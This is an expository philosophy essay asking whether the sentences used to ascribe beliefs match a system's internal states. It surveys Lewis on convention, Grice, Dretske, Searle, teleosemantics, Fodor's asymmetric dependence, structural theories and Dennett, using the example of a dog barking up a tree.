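# Intrinsic and conventional representation: do the sentences we use to ascribe beliefs match a system's internal states?

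## Meaning fixed by convention and content held by an agent

A thing represents when it presents the world as being some way, as a map presents a river as running north of a town. *Conventional representation* depends on how a community uses a sign. The word "cat" stands for cats because English speakers use it for cats. In *intrinsic representation*, a system's own state represents something without anyone interpreting it. A state in a gazelle's brain may represent a lion whether or not any scientist ever studies gazelles. Belief ascriptions involve both kinds. People use a sentence of their own language to say what a person, animal, group or machine believes, and the internal states of that system may represent the world quite differently. Philosophers of mind and language disagree about how well the sentence has to fit the state, and about what follows if it doesn't.

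Suppose a cat runs from a dog and climbs an oak. The dog stays at the foot of the oak, barking upwards, and a passer-by says, "The dog believes the cat is in the tree." This case involves an English sentence, "the cat is in the tree"; a state of the dog, whatever it is that keeps the dog at this oak and not the next one; and the passer-by's claim that the sentence describes the state. These are three different things, but they are easy to confuse because the passer-by has only one set of words for all of them. Someone can understand the sentence and know nothing about dogs, and a neuroscientist could in principle record every cell in the dog's brain and still wonder whether the passer-by was right.

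### Sentences, states and propositions

The passer-by's remark is a *belief ascription*, or belief report, which is a claim of the form "S believes that p". The words "that p" are the *that-clause*, though speakers can drop the "that" in English, as the passer-by did.

*Content* is what a sentence or a state represents to be the case. A *vehicle* is the physical thing that carries a content, such as a string of sounds, a line of ink or a pattern of neural activity. Many different vehicles can carry the same content, and a vehicle's appearance is a poor guide to its content. For example, a sentence about snow can be written in black ink. The sentence about the cat has six words in a fixed order, but it doesn't follow that the vehicle in the dog, if there is one, has six parts or any order.

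A *truth condition* is how the world must be for a sentence or a belief to be true. The sentence about the cat is true if the cat is in the tree and false otherwise. A *proposition* is what the sentence expresses, and it is the thing that is true or false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* uses the stock example of Galileo, who believed that the earth moves but presumably never said so in English. He might have said "La terra si muove". An English speaker who agrees with him believes the same proposition but uses a different sentence to express it. On the classical view, which goes back to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, to believe something is to stand in a relation to a proposition. The *attributed proposition* in the passer-by's remark is the one that the that-clause expresses in the passer-by's language. An Italian who says "il cane crede che il gatto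 sia sull'albero" attributes the same proposition to the dog, even though the dog speaks neither language.

Unlike a proposition, a sentence could have had a different truth condition. English speakers might have used "the earth moves" to mean that snow is white, but the proposition that the earth moves would still have had the same truth condition.

Philosophers often model a proposition as a set of possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way things might have been. The proposition that the cat is in the tree is the set of all worlds in which the cat is in the tree, and it is true if the actual world is in that set. The model is convenient but coarse. On this model, "the cat is in the tree" and "the cat is in the tree and 7 + 5 = 12" express the same proposition, because 7 + 5 = 12 is true in every world and so the two sentences are true in exactly the same worlds. Whether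 a sentence and an internal state have the same content can therefore depend on how finely we distinguish contents.

The dog presumably also wants the cat. Beliefs and desires differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. A belief is supposed to conform to the world, while a desire is satisfied if the world comes to conform to it. An unsatisfied desire, unlike a false belief, is therefore not a mistake.

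### How a convention gives a sentence its meaning

Sounds and ink marks have no natural tie to cats or trees, so something else must connect them. Explicit agreement can't be the general answer, because the first speakers would have needed a language in which to agree. In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis classed language use as a coordination problem, a situation in which each person does best by fitting their actions to everyone else's, and there is more than one good way for everyone to do this.

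Two states and two signals are enough to show the structure. Ann can see from an upstairs window whether the cat is in the tree or under the shed. Ben is in the garden and can't see the cat. He can fetch a ladder, which helps only with the tree, or a torch, which helps only with the shed. Ann can hang a red cloth or a blue cloth out of the window. If Ben fetches the right tool, each gets a payoff of 1, and otherwise each gets 0. The two hiding places are equally likely. Ann and Ben each have four possible plans, and the table gives the average payoff for every pair of plans.

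| | Ben: red → ladder, blue → torch | Ben: red → torch, blue → ladder | Ben: always ladder | Ben: always torch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: tree → red, shed → blue** | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| **Ann: tree → blue, shed → red** | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| **Ann: always red** | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| **Ann: always blue** | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Two combinations give the full payoff of 1. In one of them red goes with the tree, and in the other blue does. Both are stable, in that anyone who changes plan alone makes things worse: if Ann swaps her colours while Ben carries on as before, he fetches the wrong tool every time. Lewis called a pairing of this kind a signalling system. (There are also four idle combinations, at the bottom right, where Ann hangs out one colour whatever happens and Ben ignores it. Neither can improve on that alone, so the payoffs by themselves don't guarantee that signalling ever gets started.)

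The choice between red and blue for the tree is arbitrary in the sense that swapping the colours throughout leaves every payoff the same. This is true even if the hiding places aren't equally likely. Let *p* be the probability that the cat is in the tree. Without a usable signal, Ben's best plan is to bet on the likelier place, which succeeds with probability max(*p*, 1 − *p*). With either code he always succeeds, so the gain from having a code is min(*p*, 1 − *p*), the probability of the less likely place. If the cat is in the tree nine times out of ten, the gain is 0.1 with either code.

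So it matters a great deal that Ann and Ben share a code and not at all which one they share. They might settle it by talking, but they don't have to. If red went with the tree last week, by luck or by guesswork, then each has some reason to expect it again, and acting on the expectation confirms it. Lewis's definition of a convention generalises from this. A regularity in what a population does is a convention when

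- everyone conforms to it,
- everyone believes that the others conform,
- that belief gives each of them a reason to conform,
- they prefer general conformity to conformity by all but a few,
- some other regularity would have served as well, had people followed it, and
- all of this is common knowledge: each knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

The condition that there be an alternative makes conventions arbitrary. Eating is a regularity in every population, but it isn't a convention, because nothing else would do instead.

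Ann and Ben's code has only two signals, but English has no longest sentence, so nobody can have built up a separate precedent for each one. Lewis moved from signals to languages in *Languages and Language* (1975, in Gunderson's collection *Language, Mind, and Knowledge*). A language, in his technical sense, is a function that pairs sentences with truth conditions. If L(*s*) is the set of possible worlds that the language L assigns to the sentence *s*, then *s* is true in L if the actual world belongs to L(*s*). In the garden there are two such functions. One assigns to the red cloth the worlds where the cat is in the tree and to the blue cloth the worlds where it is under the shed, and the other does the reverse. Both exist as mathematical objects even if Ann never signals. The lecture notes at MIT OpenCourseWare present this as a way to reconcile two ideas of language, as a formal mapping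 and as a rule-governed activity. The mapping is the language, and the activity makes it the language of a particular population.

According to Lewis, the activity is a convention of *truthfulness and trust*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him defines people as truthful in L when they utter a sentence only if they believe what it means in L, and as trusting in L when they believe what the sentences they hear mean in L. *Lewis on languages and language* (2009) reproduces a slightly different wording, in which a truthful speaker tries never to utter a sentence that isn't true in the language. The two definitions are much the same in practice, because a speaker trying to avoid untrue sentences can only go by what she believes.

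In *Convention*, Lewis required only truthfulness. He later added trust, and Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Language Use Without Trust*, asks whether he had good reason to. The garden example suggests that he did. Ann hangs out the red cloth because of what Ben will do when he sees it, and other signallers' behaviour gives her a reason to do so only if it affects Ben. A convention that covers only signallers therefore leaves out the audience's response, which makes signalling worthwhile. But if everybody knows that everybody is truthful, sensible hearers will believe what they hear anyway, so the convention may not need a separate clause about trust.

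Philosophers have offered counterexamples to nearly every clause of Lewis's definition, and people do lie, joke and tell stories. A convention of truthfulness and trust also does not explain how, for example, a name gets attached to its bearer. But hardly anyone disputes that "the cat is in the tree" could have meant something else, and that it means what it does because of how English speakers use it. Lewis's theory makes the further claim that it has this meaning because of mutual expectations with the exact structure he describes. A reader who doubts the theory can still accept the weaker claim, which is enough to make the passer-by's sentence a conventional representation.

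People often mean something more than, or different from, what their sentences mean. Suppose Ann calls to Ben, "You'll want the ladder." Her sentence is about what Ben will want, but she means that the cat is in the tree. Paul Grice gave the standard account of what Ann is doing, which is called speaker meaning. On this account, as *Untangling the Knot of Intentionality* (Steiner, 2019) summarises it, a speaker means something when she intends her utterance to produce a belief in her audience and the audience recognises that she produced it with that intention. If Ann instead secretly scatters cat hair at the foot of the tree for Ben to find, she hasn't *told* him anything, because she intends him to believe that the cat went up without noticing that she intends it.

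Belief ascriptions involve both sentence meaning and speaker meaning. The convention determines which proposition "the cat is in the tree" expresses, given an occasion that makes clear which cat and which tree, but not what the passer-by meant, which might be only that the dog won't be leaving for a while. Anyone arguing about whether the ascription is true has to be clear about which of the two is under discussion.

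### Content an agent has for itself

Lewis explains the meaning of sentences through speakers' beliefs, and Grice explains speaker meaning through speakers' intentions. Neither account explains where the contents of those beliefs and intentions come from. Jackman, in *Convention and Language*, argues that Lewis's account requires speakers to be "conceptually autonomous," meaning that what they think can't depend on the language they share. He also thinks this requirement clashes with ordinary ascriptions, which presuppose a shared language. The dog is autonomous in this sense whether or not human speakers are. It takes part in no convention of truthfulness and trust, so if one of its states represents the cat, that state gets its content from something other than such a convention.

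In *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, Dretske (1984) tried to account for representation with very few assumptions. He defined a representational system as any system whose function is to indicate, by its various states, how things stand with some other object, condition or magnitude. Many things meet this definition. A tachometer represents how fast an engine is turning, a doorbell represents whether someone is pressing the button, and a nerve cell that fires when there is an edge in a certain part of the visual field represents the edge.

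We can ask *what* any such system represents and *how* it represents it. Dretske borrows an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Someone photographs a black horse from far away, in bad light and slightly out of focus, and the horse comes out as a blurry spot. The photograph is a picture of a black horse, but it doesn't show the horse *as* a black horse. The same distinction applies to perception. A man sees a bush beside the path, takes it for a crouching animal and runs. His state represents the bush, but represents it *as* a crouching animal.

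For systems that steer behaviour, Dretske adds that an internal state counts as cognitive only if what it represents affects, or could affect, what the animal does. By contrast, when a photograph of a black horse is used to cover a hole in a wall, what it shows is irrelevant, because a photograph of a white cow would cover the hole just as well.

The dog's state is plausibly *of* the cat, which the dog chased and is barking at, and it has the right kind of influence on the dog's behaviour. It is much harder to tell whether the state represents the cat as a cat, as the thing that smelled like that and went up there, or just as something to chase. Dretske raises the same difficulty with a wolf that ignores thousands of healthy caribou and runs down a sick one. The wolf's success would be inexplicable if it had no way of singling out defenceless caribou, but it only needs one that picks out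 the same animals for practical purposes. Responding to a halting gait would work as well as having an idea of sickness. Dretske asks whether people who say that the wolf recognised the caribou as sick, and therefore as easy prey, are assigning it a content richer than its nervous system can support. He leaves the question open, and most of what follows about the dog is a version of it.

Steiner holds a more radical view. He distinguishes between a state that is directed at an object and a state that has content, which could be true or accurate, and he holds that creatures without language have only the first kind. If he is right, the dog's state is directed at the cat but represents nothing about it. Whether thought or language comes first is a separate dispute. Here it is enough that "the dog's state is about the cat" is a weaker claim than "the dog's state has the content that the cat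 is in the tree".

Tachometers and nerve cells have so far counted alike as representational systems, but they got their functions in different ways. Dretske used this difference to sort representational systems into three types, summarised in the survey *The Nature of Consciousness*. In *conventional* systems, such as maps and codes, the elements have no power of their own to represent. Ann's red cloth is one such system. It doesn't respond to the cat, and it carries information about the cat only because Ann decides to hang it out and Ben knows the code. Gauges are a *mixed* case. The needle of a fuel gauge depends on the level in the tank, whatever anyone decides. But it also depends on other things, such as the current in the wire behind the dashboard, and people gave it the job of indicating fuel. *Natural* systems have indicator functions that no person gave them. An animal's senses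 are the obvious candidates. Theories of mental content try to explain how an internal state could get such a function, whether through evolution, learning or some other way.

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle draws the same contrast by comparing three remarks. His topic is intentionality, the philosophical term for the way a state or a sign can be about something. "I am now thirsty", said by someone who has had nothing to drink all day, literally ascribes a mental state, and if the remark is true, a feeling in the speaker makes it true. Searle calls this *intrinsic* intentionality. "My lawn is thirsty" is a figure of speech, meaning that the lawn is in a condition in which its owner would be thirsty. Searle calls this *as-if* intentionality and insists that it isn't a kind of intentionality at all. The third remark is that the French words "j'ai grand soif" mean "I am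 very thirsty". This is literally true, and the French sentence really has a meaning, but the same sounds might have meant something else or nothing. Searle calls the sentence's intentionality *derived* because it comes from the people who use it.

Lewis's conventions apply to derived intentionality. As-if intentionality matters for the dog because the passer-by's remark may ascribe beliefs to it only in the way we call the lawn thirsty. Searle would reject this reading. He counts intrinsic intentionality as part of the biology of humans and certain other animals, and says that nobody outside a philosophical debate treats the consciousness of his dog as a hypothesis. He is unsure about grasshoppers and fleas, and he groups thermostats that "perceive" a change in temperature with the lawn.

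He argues by reductio for keeping as-if cases apart from real ones. Everything in the universe behaves with some regularity, so everything behaves as if it were following a rule or pursuing a goal. A falling stone, for example, behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth. If we deny the difference between as-if and real, he says, everything becomes mental. The argument establishes that regular behaviour isn't sufficient for having beliefs. It is less effective against someone with a stricter behavioural standard, such as requiring that talk of beliefs predict what a thing will do better than physics conveniently can, which rules out the stone but arguably not the dog.

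Dretske and Searle agree about the cloth and, roughly, about the dog, but they disagree about some cases in between. Dretske treats the fuel gauge as an intermediate case, because its dependence on the tank is a natural fact that a natural system could build on. Searle's scheme has no intermediate category. For him, the needle's meaning comes from people, and a driver who says that the gauge "thinks" the tank is empty is speaking figuratively. They also use different criteria for genuine representation. Dretske's criterion is what a state has the function of indicating, which could apply to states that are never conscious, while Searle holds that mental states must be at least potentially conscious. A simple reflex circuit in an insect could therefore be a natural representational system for Dretske but a doubtful case for Searle.

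### Two senses of "intrinsic"

The word "intrinsic" has two senses that are easily confused. It can mean that the system hasn't borrowed a content from an interpreter, or that only what is inside the system settles the content. A content can be intrinsic in the first sense and still depend heavily on the outside world.

A fox's footprint is a useful comparison. A falling branch could leave a dent of exactly the same shape, but this one is a fox's footprint because a fox trod there, which is a fact about the past and about something other than the mud. It would still be a fox's footprint if no tracker ever read it.

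Searle acknowledges that his term "intrinsic" can mislead, because in ordinary speech it contrasts with "relational." For example, the moon has its mass intrinsically, but it is a satellite only in relation to the earth. Many philosophers accept "wide" content, which essentially involves relations to things outside the mind, and on the ordinary reading they would have to say that no such content is intrinsic. Searle himself rejects wide content, but he stipulates that he uses "intrinsic" only to mean real, as opposed to as-if or derived, and he says that people who believe in wide content can accept this distinction as it stands.

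According to Slater's *Naturalizing Semantics*, both Dretske and the philosopher Jerry Fodor held that a system's states can have intrinsic content *by virtue of* reliable relations with the world. Fodor's relations are present causal dependencies, while Dretske's involve the history by which a state acquired its function. Slater doubts that either kind of relation is enough to yield content, but the idea that content can be relational without being borrowed is still coherent.

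From here on, intrinsic representation means representation that a system has without an interpreter, even if it depends on the system's history and surroundings. Examining the dog's brain alone may therefore not be enough to find out what the dog's state represents, since that may depend partly on what has happened to the dog or its ancestors.

### Three questions about the dog

Wilkin (2019), in *Naturalized Representations*, gives a reason to doubt that the sentence and the state can have the same content. English distinguishes the parasol mushroom, which is good to eat, from the death cap, which is deadly. A tribe might take both for a single kind and believe that the greener ones are poisonous and the browner ones edible. Its members would pick and avoid the same mushrooms as people who use the two English words. Their success and survival do not seem to settle whether they are thinking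 "parasol mushroom" or "that kind of mushroom, when brown". The same problem arises for the dog. Its state may cover cats, or cats and squirrels, or anything small that runs, whereas the usage of English speakers fixes what the word "cat" covers.

If the contents do differ, whether the passer-by is wrong depends on what the word "believes" requires. A *representationalist about belief* thinks that to believe that the cat is in the tree is to have an internal state with that content which plays the right causal role, so a mismatch looks serious. A *dispositionalist* thinks that to believe it is to be disposed to act and react as a believer typically does. The dog's barking up the right oak goes some way towards that, whatever its internal state is like. Ascribers may also not be claiming an exact match, and an ascription may be true if its sentence is close enough for the purpose.

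A dog's internal state and the proposition we attribute to it may also differ in whether they are true. Suppose the cat leaves the tree unnoticed while the dog is still barking. If the dog's state has the content that the cat is in the tree, the state and the attributed proposition are both false. But if the state represents only that there is quarry overhead, and there is a squirrel in the tree, the state is accurate and the proposition is false. Or suppose the cat never left and is at the very top, while the dog's state represents it as being on the lowest branch. Then the state is wrong about the cat's position, but the proposition is true. In cases like these, we have to decide whether the sentence or the state determines if the dog's belief is true.

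## How an internal state comes to represent something

A convention can give a sentence its meaning only if the people who follow it already have beliefs and intentions. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, explains why we can't fully account for those beliefs in the same way, by saying that a brain state means something because somebody interprets it. If the interpreter's thought gives the brain state its meaning, we still need to explain what gives that thought its meaning, and adding another interpreter raises the same question again. Some state must therefore have a content that it doesn't owe to any other meaningful state.

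A theory of such states must explain why a state has any content at all and why it has one content and not another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* treats these as separate questions. The theory must also allow for mistakes. A belief that today is sunny is false if today is cloudy, and a state that nothing could make false wouldn't be a belief about the weather. Most philosophers who work on the problem want to answer both questions without using notions such as meaning or belief, since an answer that used them would assume what it was meant to explain.

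### Indicators and the disjunction problem

Smoke in a forest means fire, and twelve rings in a tree stump mean that the tree lived for about twelve years. In each case one thing carries information about another. The indicator account applies this idea to the brain: an internal state represents whatever it carries information about. Dretske made the idea precise. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, a state R *indicates* a condition C if C obtains and

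P(C | R) = 1,

which is to say that the probability of C, given R, is 1. The probability is relative to background conditions, such as intact wiring behind a fuel gauge. It follows at once that nothing can indicate what isn't so. If there is no fire, the smoke doesn't indicate one.

Suppose a woman has a brain state, H, that horses usually set off. One night she sees a cow across a dark field, and the cow sets off H. We want to say that she mistook the cow for a horse. Suppose also that over the years horses have set off H 95 times and cows at night have set it off 5 times, and that we can treat these frequencies as probabilities. Then

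P(horse | H) = 0.95
P(horse or cow at night | H) = 1.

So H indicates a horse or a cow at night, not just a horse. There was a cow in the field that night, so on the indicator account she was right. Any other mistake would also count as correct, because whatever causes the state becomes part of what it represents. Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, after the "or" in the content.

Lowering the required probability to 0.9 doesn't help. H would then indicate a horse, but it would still indicate a horse or a cow at night too, and nothing in the account would favour the simpler content. Thoughts that aren't mistakes also cause trouble. Boghossian points out in *Naturalizing Content* that one thought can cause another. Someone thinking about platypuses may go on to think that cows are mammals. This second thought is about cows and isn't a mistake, but no cow caused it.

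We could count only what causes the state under normal conditions, with good light and a clear view. This excludes cows, because the woman doesn't confuse them with horses by day. But it isn't obvious why H should keep its daytime meaning after dark, rather than mean "horse" in good light and "horse or cow" in bad light. Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory, which covers only states that represent natural kinds, instead compares causes by how reliably they set off the state. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, a creature meets things of three kinds. The first kind sets off a state on 4 of 6 occasions, the second on 3 of 3, and the third on 1 of 4. The state represents the second kind, although the first has set it off more often. By this test H doesn't represent cows, since they rarely set it off. But the question "What animal goes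 'oink, oink'?" may set off a child's pig state more reliably than pigs do, and if questions count as a kind, the theory implies that the child's state represents the question.

Another problem is to explain why H represents the horse and not the light that reaches the woman's eyes. A horse sets off H by reflecting light into her eyes, so H carries information about patterns of light as well as about horses. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, call solving both problems with a single theory "the hard problem".

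### Functions that come from selection and learning

Functions are useful here because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood. *Teleosemantics* is the name for theories that explain content through functions. Most of its supporters think a thing's function is whatever earlier things of its type did that led natural selection, or a similar process, to preserve the type.

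Dretske revised his account along these lines, so that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. He looked for the simplest natural case of error and considered sea bacteria that thrive only where there is little oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them align with the earth's magnetic field and so steer them down to oxygen-free sediment. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim upwards and die. This is misrepresentation if the magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-free sediment. But if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they were accurate and the bacteria were unlucky. The magnets helped earlier bacteria find the sediment by lining up with the field, so selection seems to have favoured them for indicating both.

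His answer was to require learning. If an animal can learn to recognise the same thing by ever new signs, there is no fixed list of signs for its state to represent, so the state more plausibly represents the thing itself. As Stephen Stich describes the theory, through conditioning, a state that indicates some condition comes to cause a movement *because* it indicates that condition, and from then on it has the function of indicating it.

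Fodor objected that learning doesn't settle whether H represents only horses. If a cow had wandered past in the dark while the woman was still learning about horses, it would have set off H then too, so perhaps she learned "horse or cow at night". We can't reply that her teacher meant horses, because the content would then come from the teacher's thoughts. Slater also concludes that Dretske's appeal to learning fails to make misrepresentation possible. A supporter of Dretske can answer that it matters why the learning happened. If H came to make the woman reach for a saddle because saddles are useful with horses, then cows did nothing to give H its function, even if one occasionally set it off.

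Ruth Millikan and Papineau build their theories on this point, paying more attention to how an organism uses a state than to what causes it. In one of Millikan's examples, a beaver slaps its tail on the water and other beavers dive. The splash represents danger at that place and time, because danger had to accompany the splash for diving to help beavers survive in the usual way on past occasions. If there is no danger, the splash is false, and the beavers that dive waste their energy. Millikan calls the animal that splashes a producer and those that dive consumers. Inside a single animal, the producer might be a sensory system and the consumer a motor system.

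Papineau gives a general formula. If a consumer responds to a state R with behaviour B, and the consumer's biological purpose is to achieve an end E, then R represents the condition C that ensures that B will achieve E. Vervet monkeys, for example, look up when they hear a certain alarm call, which protects them if an eagle is coming, so the call represents an eagle. Papineau supposes for the sake of argument that clouds and aeroplanes cause most of these calls. Nearly all of them could be false. If ignoring an eagle is 1,000 times as harmful to a monkey as looking up, then looking up is worthwhile whenever the chance of an eagle is above 1 in 1,000. The call still represents an eagle, because looking up brings a benefit only when there is one. An indicator account couldn't give this result. The formula also explains why the call doesn't represent light from the eagle's feathers, since that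 light doesn't harm monkeys.

Papineau holds that in animals with desires, the desire determines the end that behaviour serves. Suppose a man who wants food goes to the fridge. The relevant belief is true if there is food in the fridge, because that is what makes the trip satisfy his desire. But he acts on many beliefs at once, including one about where the fridge is, so Papineau applies the formula to whole sets of beliefs and works out each belief's truth condition by comparing the sets it belongs to.

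Paul Pietroski imagined a case against theories of this kind. The kimu are simple, colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them an internal state triggered by red things, which they also come to like. Every dawn, these kimu climb a hill to see the red sunrise. Their only predators, the snorf, hunt in the valley at dawn, so these kimu survive and multiply. The state helped them only by keeping them away from snorf, so on Millikan's theory it represents the absence of snorf. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it will eagerly walk into a crowd of snorf if someone plants a red flag there, so Pietroski thinks the state surely represents red.

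Papineau replies that we are imagining more than the story contains. If the kimu had a general visual system that they could also use to find apples or avoid blood, their state might well represent red. If the state does nothing except get them up the hill at dawn, it's less strange to read it as "no predators here". Karen Neander takes the other side. On her theory, a sensory state represents what the system has the function of *responding to* when it produces the state. The visual system of the kimu responds to red and has no sensitivity to snorf, so selection can't have favoured it for responding to them. The state is then in error when something that isn't red sets it off. (Philosophers disagree in the same way about what goes on in a frog that snaps at a fly.)

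Neander also addresses the problem of distance by arguing that selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. A common objection to her theory is that thoughts about tomorrow are not caused by tomorrow. She avoids this objection by restricting the theory to sensory states, but concepts like *tomorrow* then need another explanation.

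No version of teleosemantics could cover much if a state needed ancestors with exactly its content. The dog's ancestors never had a state about this cat in this oak. Millikan therefore allows *derived* functions. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) explains that an item gets a derived function from the function of the device that produces it. A chameleon's skin may turn a shade that no chameleon has ever had, and the shade still has the function of matching the branch the chameleon is sitting on, because the mechanism that produces it has the function of matching whatever is there. Similarly, a bee's dance can represent nectar at a distance and in a direction that no earlier dance represented.

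Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and by coincidence the matter there forms a molecule-for-molecule copy of a living person. The philosopher Donald Davidson called this copy Swampman. He talks and behaves just like the original, but he has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything, so according to teleosemantics none of his states represents anything. To many people this is absurd. Some supporters of the theory accept the result and say that a good theory can justify rejecting an intuition, just as biology justified rejecting the intuition that whales are fish. Papineau says instead that teleosemantics describes what representation consists of in the actual world, as chemistry describes what water consists of, so imaginary cases don't count against it. He accepts that if a real Swampman turned up, the theory would be false. Nobody expects one, but it is odd for a theory of what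 representation *is* to depend on whether one turns up.

### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own theory needs no history. On his view, the woman's state H means "horse" if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a law that horses cause H.
2. Anything else that causes H does so only because horses do. If horses stopped causing H, cows at night would stop too, but if cows stopped, horses would carry on as before.
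3. This dependence holds at the present time, and isn't just a matter of which cause came first.

The cow can now set off H without becoming part of its content, because its power to do so depends *asymmetrically* on the power of horses to do so. Horses could still set off H if cows could not. The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell made them salivate only because food had done so earlier, but their salivation doesn't mean "food".

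Boghossian restates the theory in terms of possible worlds. The theory requires a world in which horses cause H and nothing else does, and this world must be closer to ours than any world in which something else causes H and horses don't. He argues that Fodor therefore relies on a possible situation in which only the right things cause the state, an assumption Fodor criticised in other theories.

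The problem of distance arises here in a sharper form. Horses cause H only by producing patterns of light, sound and smell, and those patterns would cause H even without a horse. So the power of horses to cause H seems to depend on the power of the patterns to cause it, and H should mean the patterns. Fodor replied that there is no definite set of patterns for H to mean. Depending on what else a person believes, almost any pattern could make them think of a horse, and an endless list of patterns can't be the content of a simple concept. Boghossian has doubts about this reply but grants it for the sake of argument.

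The source of the dependence is harder to explain. The obvious explanation, that cows set off H because the woman takes them for horses, presupposes that H means "horse". Fodor can answer that the dependence only has to exist, and that his theory doesn't have to explain it. But the dependence may not exist. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa point out that a well-placed electrode could presumably set off H in someone's brain whether or not horses could, and then the second condition fails.

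### Structural correspondence

A map represents a town partly because the relations between its marks match the relations between the streets. Some internal states may represent in a similar way. Suppose an oak, a shed, a gate and a pond stand in that order along a path, and a dog has four internal states that form a chain, in which each state readily activates its neighbours. There are 24 ways to pair the four states with the four landmarks, but only two always match neighbouring states with neighbouring landmarks. One pairs the first state in the chain with the oak and the last with the pond, and the other reverses this order.

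Structure therefore rules out most of the pairings, but two remain. A bigger problem is that the same chain also matches four notes of a scale, four consecutive months, and any other four things in a row. If we may pick any relation we like, we can put *any* four things in a row, so a correspondence by itself is too easy to find.

In Nicholas Shea's theory, varitel semantics, a structural correspondence counts as representation only if the system uses it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shea requires that the system produce some outcome robustly, across various inputs and conditions. Natural selection, learning or the system's own survival must have stabilised that outcome. The system must also produce it through internal components that have a usable relation to the environment, which can be a correlation or a structural match. If the dog has learned to find its way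 to the pond by running through its chain of states, the chain represents the garden rather than the months. If the owner then moves the gate and the chain still places it beside the shed, the chain misrepresents the garden.

Critics object that too many things meet these requirements. A plant that closes its flowers in response to either cold or darkness counts as minimally robust. Tyler Burge makes this objection to teleological theories in general, arguing that talk of representation explains nothing about plants and bacteria. Shea defends a moderately generous view of what can represent, and argues that the resulting contents explain why behaviour succeeds or fails. Peter Schulte accepts Burge's standard. To meet it, he adds the requirement that a sensory system represents only if it has a constancy mechanism, such as one that registers an object as the same size whether it is near or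 far.

### Conscious experience

These theories all start from causes, functions and structures, but some philosophers think a theory of representation should start from experience. When someone sees a red apple, it seems to them that something red and round is in front of them. On this view, that seeming already has a content, fixed by the character of the experience, and the experience is mistaken if nothing red and round is there.

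Terence Horgan and John Tienson argue that some content depends only on what is inside a person. They imagine two people whose experiences are exactly alike, leaving open how much of what either experiences is real. Things seem the same to both, so they share some content. Horgan and Tienson add that a person's experience depends only on what is inside the person, because outside events trigger experiences but aren't part of them. At most, their argument shows that theories based on outside causes don't cover all content.

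Papineau accepts that conscious states represent but denies that they do so *because* of their conscious character, which in his view could have gone with a different content or with none. Dretske and Michael Tye reverse the explanation, holding that what an experience is like depends on what it represents, which in turn depends on the person's surroundings. Defenders of the experience-based view can reply that if Swampman has a sensation of red, then presumably it seems to him that something is red, which already looks like a content even though he has no history. This reply works only if Swampman would have sensations, which Dretske denies. An experience-based theory also helps little with the dog, because we have no independent way to find out what its experience is like.

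### Dennett on whether any representation is intrinsic

Daniel Dennett accepts that functions give our states their content, and concludes that the content isn't intrinsic in any strong sense. His example is a drinks machine, built in the United States, that takes quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a state, Q, and it releases a drink. If a worthless metal disc of the right size and weight puts it into Q, that is an error. Someone then moves the machine to Panama and uses it to collect quarter-balboas, a local coin that it can't distinguish from a US quarter. Although nothing inside the machine has changed, quarter-balboas now put it into Q correctly and US quarters do so by mistake.

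Dennett thinks this is true of our own beliefs as well as of a drinks machine, though most people think their beliefs are different. He regards human beings as artefacts that natural selection designed to preserve genes, so our states owe their content to that process much as Q owes its content to the machine's designers and owners. *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* credits the theory of natural selection with uniting the world of physics and the world of meaning and purpose, because it explains how good design can come about without anyone understanding it. If the function of a state is indeterminate, as it seems to be in the bacteria, Dennett accepts that what the state represents is indeterminate too.

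Searle's answer relies on his distinction between intrinsic, derived and as-if intentionality. Natural selection has no thoughts or aims, so our beliefs can't derive their content from it, and when we say it "designed" us to do something, we ascribe only as-if intentionality to it. Searle also holds that functions depend on an observer. The heart pumps blood whatever anyone thinks, but he says we call this its function because we value survival. If he is right about functions, he has an objection to every kind of teleosemantics, not only to Dennett.

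Dretske still appeals to functions but rejects Dennett's conclusion, because he classes the functions of an animal's senses as natural. He also sees a difference between the machine and an animal that learns. An engineer connected Q to the release mechanism because the engineer knew which coins would produce Q. Conditioning connects an animal's state to a movement because of what the state indicates, and nobody has to know what it indicates.

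Dennett's comparison is compatible with intrinsic representation if that only means representation without an interpreter, because natural selection doesn't interpret anything. It is a stronger objection to the idea that our states have a precise content beyond what their functions determine. Searle appeals to consciousness to explain that precision and Dretske appeals to learning, but both answers are open to the objections above.

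### Content without public sentences

None of these theories uses the sentences of a public language to fix what an internal state represents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supporters of causal theories usually choose to explain the content of thoughts first and leave languages like English or Japanese for a separate account. Animals could apparently think before any of them had a system of communication, and infants seem to represent a good deal before they can talk. Millikan's theory covers sentences as well as brain states, but each has its own producers and consumers, so the theory doesn't guarantee that a given sentence matches a given state.

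The dog under the oak shows how much they can differ. On Papineau's formula, its state represents whatever would make waiting there succeed. If the dog wants anything it can catch, a squirrel would satisfy that condition as well as a cat. On Neander's theory, a sensory state of the dog represents something with a certain look or smell. On Fodor's theory, the state means "cat" only if squirrels trigger it because cats do, and there is no particular reason to expect that. If cats and squirrels each trigger it independently, it can't mean "cat". None of these theories appeals to English usage, which determines what the word "cat" covers.

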